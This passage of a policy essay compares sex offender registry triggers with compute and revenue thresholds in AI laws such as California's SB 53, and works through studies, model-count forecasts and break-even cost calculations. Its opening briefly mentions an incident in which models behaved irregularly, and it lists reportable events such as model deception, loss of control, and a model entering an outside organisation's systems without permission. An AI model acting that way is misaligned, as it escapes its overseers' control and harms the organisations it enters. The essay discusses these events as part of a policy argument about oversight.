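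The developer holds those details and makes the first judgement. If it concludes that the risk has not materially increased, it sends the state nothing, so the state has no record with which to question that conclusion. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Outside investigators can help only as far as the company lets them. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour. According to Mission Local, they looked at an 18-day period, though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They published a critical and useful report, but the company under review had decided which questions they could investigate.

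Arnold and Llerena would make an incident reportable if it is likely to change what the government or public understands about risk. That would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but other incidents could be reportable without proof of either. They would keep the narrower categories for more burdensome duties.

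Whether a result is "likely to change what the government understands" is a matter of judgement, so a cautious company might report every odd result and a less cautious one might report none. A legislature could reduce the problem by also requiring a report after certain events, such as a model entering an outside organisation's systems without permission or someone stealing a model's parameters. Officials could check whether these events had happened without first agreeing on how dangerous the model was. SB 53 instead makes even a simple report depend on harm or a difficult judgement about risk.

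More reports would add some burden. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a short notice first and the details later, once they have dealt with the problem, and that agencies keep trade secrets confidential. Current state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, so even a broad reporting rule would be light compared with large developers' other duties.

### The incentive not to look

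If a finding of danger triggers duties, a developer can sometimes avoid them by not making the finding. Suppose an optional test costs $500,000 and has a 30% chance of revealing an ability that would oblige the company to spend $20 million on safeguards. The expected cost of running it is

$0.5 million + 0.3 × $20 million = $6.5 million

Skipping testing costs a company nothing unless its model later causes harm that the company has to pay for. Developers have other reasons to test, including their reputations, their customers and concern about what they are building. But the law would discourage testing, most strongly for the company that most expected bad results.

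Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, a company gains by skipping it or doing it less rigorously. SB 53 leaves room for the same problem, because large developers write their own frameworks and those that promise less have fewer commitments to violate. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than adopting a voluntary plan of one's choice and being honest about it.

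Risk assessment for offender registries mostly doesn't depend on the offender's cooperation, because evaluators can work from existing files even if he refuses an interview. AI evaluators, however, need access that the developer controls.

Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements as a remedy. Every developer above the entry threshold would have to run certain tests, whatever results it expected, so it could no longer save $6.5 million by skipping one.

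Requiring developers to test their models would not ensure that the tests were good. A developer could give the model too little time, let it try each problem only once, or leave on the safeguards that make it refuse. A useful minimum standard would have to specify these test conditions as well as the subjects to be tested. It would also need a consequence for missing or inadequate tests. A regulator could treat a model as having a dangerous capability until its developer had tested for it properly, so that developers would benefit from thorough tests rather than weak ones.

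METR has argued for reports at regular intervals, because a deadline tied to a model's release encourages companies to rush. Regular reports would also cover models that a company uses internally but never sells, like the unreleased prototype involved in the Hugging Face incident.

That incident complicates the case for more testing, because it began with the kind of demanding evaluation that a minimum requirement might call for. If companies were penalised for every embarrassing result, they would have reason to choose easier tests. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that finding problems does not hurt them. Developers would still have to contain a dangerous model while they tested it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that in August the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during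 training and evaluation, and stronger security. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told him that such rules might be necessary but would also protect large developers from smaller rivals that could not afford them.

Any list of required tests will also go out of date. Companies may train their models to do well on it, and evaluators will discover dangers that the list omits. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have limited power to revise reporting rules, and agencies would need the same power over required tests. California's legislature could keep deciding which developers SB 53 covers while letting an agency update the tests, since developers would know in advance that they had to be tested, even if they did not yet know every question.

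## What covering too many costs, and what missing one costs

Every trigger covers some harmless cases and misses some dangerous ones, so a legislature has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other. Registries have existed long enough for researchers to study both mistakes. AI laws are much newer, and most of the numbers about them are forecasts or assumptions.

### Telling the police and telling the public

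The harm from missing someone depends on what covering him would have prevented. Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, tried to measure this with monthly police data from 15 states between 1991 and 2005. They separated registration, which gives an offender's details only to the police, from notification, which makes them public.

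Their method relies on the size of each registry. A notification law cannot change how registered people behave if nobody is registered yet, so any fall in crime at that point must come from other people who want to stay off the list. Changes that appear as the registry grows reflect the behaviour of those on it. If R is the number of registrants per 10,000 residents, the estimated changes in yearly sex offences per 10,000 residents are

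registration: 0.36 − 0.098 × R

adding notification: −1.17 + 0.082 × R

The average registry had about 16 registrants per 10,000 residents. At that size, registration alone reduced reported sex offences by 1.21 per 10,000 residents a year, or 13% of the average rate. Adding notification increased them by an estimated 0.14, too little to distinguish from zero. A University of Chicago press release, *Studies question effectiveness of sex offender laws* (2011), presented this as a slight rise in crime, which is more than the estimate supports. With a small registry of 4.7 registrants per 10,000 residents, notification prevented a further 0.78 offences per 10,000 residents a year. By the formula, that benefit disappears at about 14 registrants per 10,000.

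Prescott and Rockoff think publicity deters people who have not yet offended but gives those already listed less to lose. They suggest that states register most offenders with the police and publish the details of only a few. Minnesota's levels work roughly this way.

The evidence for registration itself is moderate. The 13% figure falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When Prescott and Rockoff allowed for each state's own crime trend, the estimated benefit of each extra registrant shrank by about a third. Their data also cover only reported crimes, and victims report fewer than half of rapes and sexual assaults. But the laws had no consistent relationship with car theft, fraud or four other kinds of crime, so a general fall in crime probably does not explain the result. The clearest reduction was in offences against neighbours and acquaintances, while offences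 by strangers did not fall.

Agan (2011), in *Sex Offender Registries*, found no benefit in any of three tests. States' sex crime rates did not change appreciably after their registries began. Agan also followed more than 9,000 sex offenders who left prison in 1994, about half of them in states where they had to register. Those who had to register were slightly more likely to reoffend. In Washington, D.C., the number of registrants living on a city block did not predict the number of sex crime arrests on that block.

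The first of these tests may conflict with Prescott and Rockoff less than it seems to. If the benefit increases as the registry grows, a comparison that starts when the list is nearly empty could miss it. The results also depend on the date used for each state's registration law. Prescott and Rockoff checked these dates and found that they and three earlier studies agreed on the exact date in only 12 of 51 jurisdictions. Agan's prison data are harder to discount, because they follow the people whom registration is supposed to restrain. But states that already had registries in 1994 may have differed from the others in ways that also affected reoffending.

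Publishing offenders' names was meant to reduce reoffending, but neither study found that it does. Researchers still disagree about whether a list held only by the police reduces reoffending.

### What being listed does to a person

The best evidence of harm concerns children. *Effects of juvenile sex offender registration on adolescent well-being* (Letourneau, Harris and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 251 boys in treatment for harmful or inappropriate sexual behaviour, 73 of whom were or had been registered. The registered boys had more severe suicidal thoughts and were more likely to have attempted suicide in the past 30 days. They were also five times as likely to say that an adult had approached them for sex in the past year. Unexpectedly, they reported more support from other people, perhaps because their families had stepped in to help.

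A survey like this cannot show that registration caused all of these differences, since the registered boys may have had more serious problems to begin with. But the possible harm is grave, and there is little sign of a benefit. Letourneau, Sandler and colleagues (2018), in *Juvenile Registration and Notification Policy Effects*, compared first-time sex offence charges against children before and after six states began registering juveniles. They used assault and robbery charges as a check on other changes in juvenile justice. Registration was not associated with a fall in first-time sex offences in any of the six states.

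Most of these children would not have reoffended anyway. *Sex offender registration and notification act with adolescents*, a review by Alexander, Falligant and colleagues (2023), cites pooled research on 33,783 cases in which about 5% committed another sex offence over an average of nearly five years. Registering all of them would therefore cover about 19 who did not reoffend in that time for each one who did.

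The review also collects evidence on money, school and work. Human Rights Watch interviewed 296 people who had either offended as children or were immediate relatives of someone who had. It estimated that registering costs $800 to $2,000 a year in fees and other expenses, and 52% of registered respondents said they had lost access to school or had their schooling severely interrupted. In a separate survey of adults listed on university registries, two thirds had lost a job or been refused one because of their status. That survey had only 26 respondents, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk to a human rights group, so these percentages are a poor guide to registrants in general.

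Housing restrictions come from separate laws, but they usually apply because a person is a registered or convicted sex offender. According to Alexander and colleagues, at least 30 states have them, often barring homes within 1,000 or 2,500 feet of a school. A 2,500-foot limit rules out about 0.7 square miles around each school, so 50 evenly spaced schools could put most of a 40-square-mile city off limits. The review finds little evidence that living near a school is related to reoffending.

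Registration can also turn a harmless person into a criminal. He can go to prison for missing an appointment, although Alexander and colleagues cite research in which failure to register did not significantly predict another sex crime. Neighbors bear some of the cost too. Prescott and Rockoff cite two studies, one co-written by Rockoff, in which house prices fell near registrants' homes.

### Whether a long list becomes less useful

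All of that harm would occur even if the registry held only one name. Listing too many people can also hurt those who use the registry, because police and parents have limited attention to give it. This second harm should grow as the registry does.

Police time is the easiest burden to calculate. Suppose a county has 1,000 registrants, with 70% in the top federal tier and the rest in the middle tier. That 70% is close to the share in the four-state study of released prisoners. The top tier reports four times a year and the middle tier twice, which makes 3,400 appointments. At half an hour each, they take 1,700 hours, or roughly one officer's working year. If the county instead had 100 people reporting quarterly, 200 twice a year and 700 once, there would be 1,500 appointments, taking 750 hours. The officer could spend the 950 hours saved checking whether the riskiest 100 live where they say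 they do.

Prescott and Rockoff looked for signs that large registries overwhelm the police or the public. If so, each additional registrant should reduce crime by less than the one before. They found no such pattern, only tiny and statistically insignificant departures from a constant effect per registrant. They also doubt that residents are overwhelmed, since a longer state list usually means only two or three names in a neighbourhood.

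That is evidence against the common claim that long registries fail because of their length. But the largest registry in their data had fewer than 40 people per 10,000 residents, and the data end in 2005, before Congress passed the current federal standards. Agan's result for Washington suggests a different weakness, which is that a registrant's address may not help predict where crimes happen. If so, a shorter list of addresses would not help much either, unless officials were good at choosing which names to keep.

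AI laws could have a similar problem with paperwork. Maldonado argues that covering too many developers blurs the distinction between frontier models and the much larger number of capable ones. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, notes that SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter, even if nothing has changed. It warns that companies may fill in the forms without telling officials anything useful. A small office could properly read the 48 summaries a year that a dozen large developers would send, but it could much more easily overlook a worrying one among the 800 that two hundred developers would send.

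### How many models each line would cover

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will cross each compute threshold. They projected the world's total computation for AI, expecting it to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast of the total number of models released by each date, with a 90% range in brackets.

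| Training compute | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |

The same method gives ranges that contain the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning used data from those years to build the forecast, so the match is weaker support than it would otherwise be. Their source, a database kept by Epoch AI, includes only notable models, so the forecast may be too low. It may also be too high for any one law, since many of the models will never be on sale in Europe or the United States.

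Epoch AI's own forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), is similar. It is the source of Maldonado's figures of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure falls to about 10 if investment stalls and rises to about 80 if it booms. In the same scenarios, the 2030 figure falls to 61 or rises to 528. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement does little to confirm either.

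Actual counts are uncertain too. In a list that runs to about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that might be. It had to infer the compute for many of them from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, so the true figure could easily be below California's threshold of 10^26. Anthropic said in December that outsiders generally overestimate its compute, so forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 may be too high, at least for that company.

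About a dozen developers made the 33 models on Epoch's list, so duties that apply once to each company, such as publishing a safety framework, will multiply more slowly than duties that apply to each model. Most of the developers were large technology companies or well-funded AI laboratories, but one was Aramco, the Saudi oil company.

### A line that moves with the largest model

A legislature could instead set the threshold relative to the largest model trained so far. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator looks up the largest existing training run every three months. For the next three months, extra duties would apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute.

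They forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028. The fixed thresholds would cover more every year, with a median of about 48 new models crossing 10^25 in 2028 and about 34 crossing 10^26. A regulator with a relative threshold could plan for a fairly constant workload, though the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35 models a year. It could also cover only models trained with at least about a third as much compute as the largest, which would bring in 6 to 8 a year.

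But the rule could exempt a model because a competitor trained a larger one. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25. If another company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26. A new model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been covered last quarter but no longer is, although it is just as capable of helping someone attack a hospital. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

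A relative threshold is also less predictable. A company planning a year-long training run cannot know what its rivals will have built by the time it finishes, and rivals keep their totals secret. A fixed number better meets California's criterion that developers should know early whether a definition covers them. A regulator could reduce the problem by announcing the threshold a year ahead and never raising it for models already in training.

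### What the duties cost

People on both sides of the AI debate talk about compliance costs but seldom give figures. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" and Reason Foundation describes SB 53's duties as light, but neither estimates the cost. Developers covered by SB 53 presumably know what they spend on it, so a legislature considering a lower threshold could ask them.

As a rough illustration, suppose a developer assigns three employees to the safety framework, the model reports and the incident reports, at $250,000 each, and spends another $250,000 on lawyers. These invented figures come to $1 million a year, which is very little for a company spending $70 million on the chips for one training run. The cost would rise if more states passed laws with different definitions. Reason Foundation cites a Michigan bill with thresholds based on spending instead of operations, with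 minimums of $100 million for a company's yearly total and $5 million for a single model.

Heavy duties cost more mainly because of delay. Suppose an outside audit and the extra safety work cost $5 million, and the developer must wait 30 days for approval while losing $1.5 million a day in sales. The total is $50 million, 90% of it from waiting. If the regulator decided in ten days, the total would fall to $20 million with the same tests. The yearly Illinois audit does not delay a release, so its cost is probably much closer to that of the light duties than to that of the heavy ones.

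### Sacks's objection

David Sacks objects that the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft federal bill would cover too many companies. In a post on 17 October 2026, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November he said the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations behind leading models, and that large laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

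His last point is sound. If compliance costs $1 million regardless of a company's size, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 10% for one earning $10 million. An established laboratory might even welcome a rule that burdens its competitors more.

The rest is overstated. Some leading models took far less than 10^27 operations to train. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26, so a threshold of 10^26 would miss them, which is a good reason to consider a lower one. Even the top of Kumar and Manning's range is only 306 models above 10^25 worldwide by the end of 2028, probably from a much smaller number of companies. Most Silicon Valley companies build products on other companies' models and train nothing near that size.

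A fixed compute threshold could eventually cover many start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024. If the price of computation fell by a third each year, the same run would cost about $2 million three years later, which many start-ups could afford.

A revenue test would deal with most of this. California, New York and Illinois reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Maldonado notes that a House draft called the Great American AI Act uses matching language. Under such a test, a start-up with $10 million in revenue could train a model using more than 10^25 operations and owe only the basic duties, or none if Congress exempted small companies. Sacks's objection would still apply to a bill that used compute alone.

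Revenue is a poor indicator of danger, so the exemption would spare a small company that released a dangerous model for anyone to download, as well as the well-funded laboratories without sales that California's review aims to cover. A revenue test reduces over-inclusion of start-ups but increases under-inclusion, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many dangerous models small companies make.

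*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks also wants product liability, rather than official approval, to discipline AI companies. Under liability, a company whose model never hurts anyone pays no damages, so the law needs no threshold. This works best for harms that a company can afford to compensate. If a start-up worth $50 million contributes to a $10 billion disaster, it could pay only half a percent of the damage before going bankrupt, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much too little reason for caution.

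### A break-even sum for a registry

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people have a qualifying conviction and 100 of them will commit another sex crime. A fixed trigger covers all 1,000, 900 of them needlessly. An assessment about as accurate as Static-99R might flag 60% of the 100 who will reoffend and clear 70% of the other 900. It would then cover 270 people needlessly and miss 40 who reoffend.

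Let c be the cost of one needless inclusion, d the cost of one miss and a the cost of one assessment. The costs of the mistakes and the assessments are then

fixed trigger: 900c

assessed trigger: 270c + 40d + 1,000a

The fixed trigger is cheaper when

40d + 1,000a > 630c

If assessments are free, this means d must be more than 15.75 times c. A legislator who thinks missing a reoffender is 20 times as bad as registering a harmless person should prefer the fixed trigger, and one who thinks it is 10 times as bad should prefer assessment. Many people would put the ratio far above 16 if registration meant one appointment a year with the police, but fewer would if it meant a lifetime on a public website.

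The break-even point also depends heavily on the base rate. If only 50 of the 1,000 would reoffend, d would have to be more than about 33 times c, and if only 20 would, more than about 86 times c. A fixed trigger is therefore particularly hard to defend for children, because few of them reoffend and registration may harm them more.

All of this assumes that covering a person prevents the crime he would have committed, which is too generous. If registration stops only one in ten such crimes, each miss does the public a tenth as much harm, and d has to exceed 157.5 times c. Prescott and Rockoff's 13% is a share of all reported sex offences, not of those by registrants, so it can't be used as the prevention rate here. If Agan is right that registration prevents nothing, no value of d can justify it. The fixed trigger would then be more wasteful than the assessed one, but the best choice would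 be to register nobody.

At roughly $2,000 a year, ten years of fees and other costs come to $20,000, ignoring lost wages and everything that is hard to price. If assessments were free and registration prevented every crime, the fixed trigger would be cheaper if each missed crime cost more than $315,000. If registration prevented one crime in ten, that break-even figure would be $3.15 million. If each assessment cost $1,000, the first figure would fall only to $290,000, because scoring a man from his file costs little compared with ten years of duties.

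### The same sum for fifty models

Now suppose 50 models cross a compute threshold in a year and five of them are dangerous. If an assessment is as accurate as the one above, it will on average clear 31.5 of the 45 harmless models and miss two of the dangerous ones. The fixed trigger is cheaper when

2d + 50a > 31.5c

The next table uses the earlier figures of $1 million for light duties and $50 million for heavy ones, plus an assumed cost of $2 million per assessment.

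| | Light duties | Heavy duties |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by clearing 31.5 harmless models | $31.5 million | $1,575 million |
| Cost of assessing all 50 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Fixed trigger is cheaper if each miss costs more than | $0 | $737.5 million |

When duties are light, assessing the models costs three times as much as it could save. An assessment costs $2 million, while the paperwork it might spare a company costs $1 million, so the fixed trigger is cheaper however much a miss costs.

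With heavy duties, the answer depends on d, which for AI is an expected loss:

d = chance that the model causes a disaster × damage × share of the damage that the duties would prevent

Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, and heavy duties would prevent half of it. Then d is $1 billion and the fixed trigger is cheaper. If the chance is 0.1%, d is $100 million and assessment is much cheaper. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to estimate it from.

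The table assumes that a cleared model loses no time, but delay can also change the result. If all 50 models had to wait ten days for their assessments, at $1.5 million a day, each assessment would cost $17 million including the delay. The fixed trigger would then be cheaper if a miss cost more than $362.5 million, about half the earlier figure.

The calculation compares two designs for choosing which models to cover, but it does not show that the duties are worth their cost. Light duties for all 50 models would cost $50 million a year. If five of those models are dangerous, the duties would have to prevent an average of $10 million in damage per dangerous model to justify that cost, for example by removing a 1% chance of a $1 billion attack. The calculation also leaves out dangerous models below the threshold, which neither design would find.

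Registry officials could replace most of the invented figures with measured ones, whereas AI regulators mostly could not.

| Input | Registries | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Known | Forecasts with wide ranges |
| Share that are dangerous | Known for detected crimes | Unknown |
| Errors in assessment | Measured on thousands of men | Unknown for catastrophic harm |
| Cost of an assessment | Easy to find out | Testing costs are knowable, delay less so |
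| Cost of a needless inclusion | Partly known from surveys | Known mainly to the companies |
| Harm that coverage prevents | Disputed | Unknown |

### Why the two fields come out differently

Stigma makes needless inclusion much worse for people than for companies. A registrant who wins removal after ten years does not get back the job he lost in the first year, and old copies of his entry may stay online. A developer that leaves a list of frontier companies has lost only what it spent on compliance, and being on the list might even have impressed some customers.

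Increasing the number of cases does not by itself change the break-even ratio. In the registry example, the ratio would stay at 15.75 with 10,000 people instead of 1,000, because every term would grow tenfold. But the cost of developing an instrument like Static-99R, like the cost of writing a good rule in Kaplow's argument, is easier to justify when officials will use it thousands of times. With 50 models a year, regulators can examine each one closely but will learn slowly whether their judgements were right.

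A heavier duty places a greater burden on harmless cases, but it may also prevent more harm, which would make missing a dangerous case worse. Annual reporting to the police and publication online are both called registration, yet Prescott and Rockoff found evidence that the first may reduce reoffending and the second may increase it. A legislature has to weigh the benefits and burdens of each duty separately, because the same statute may contain one duty worth imposing on everyone above the threshold and another worth imposing on hardly anyone.
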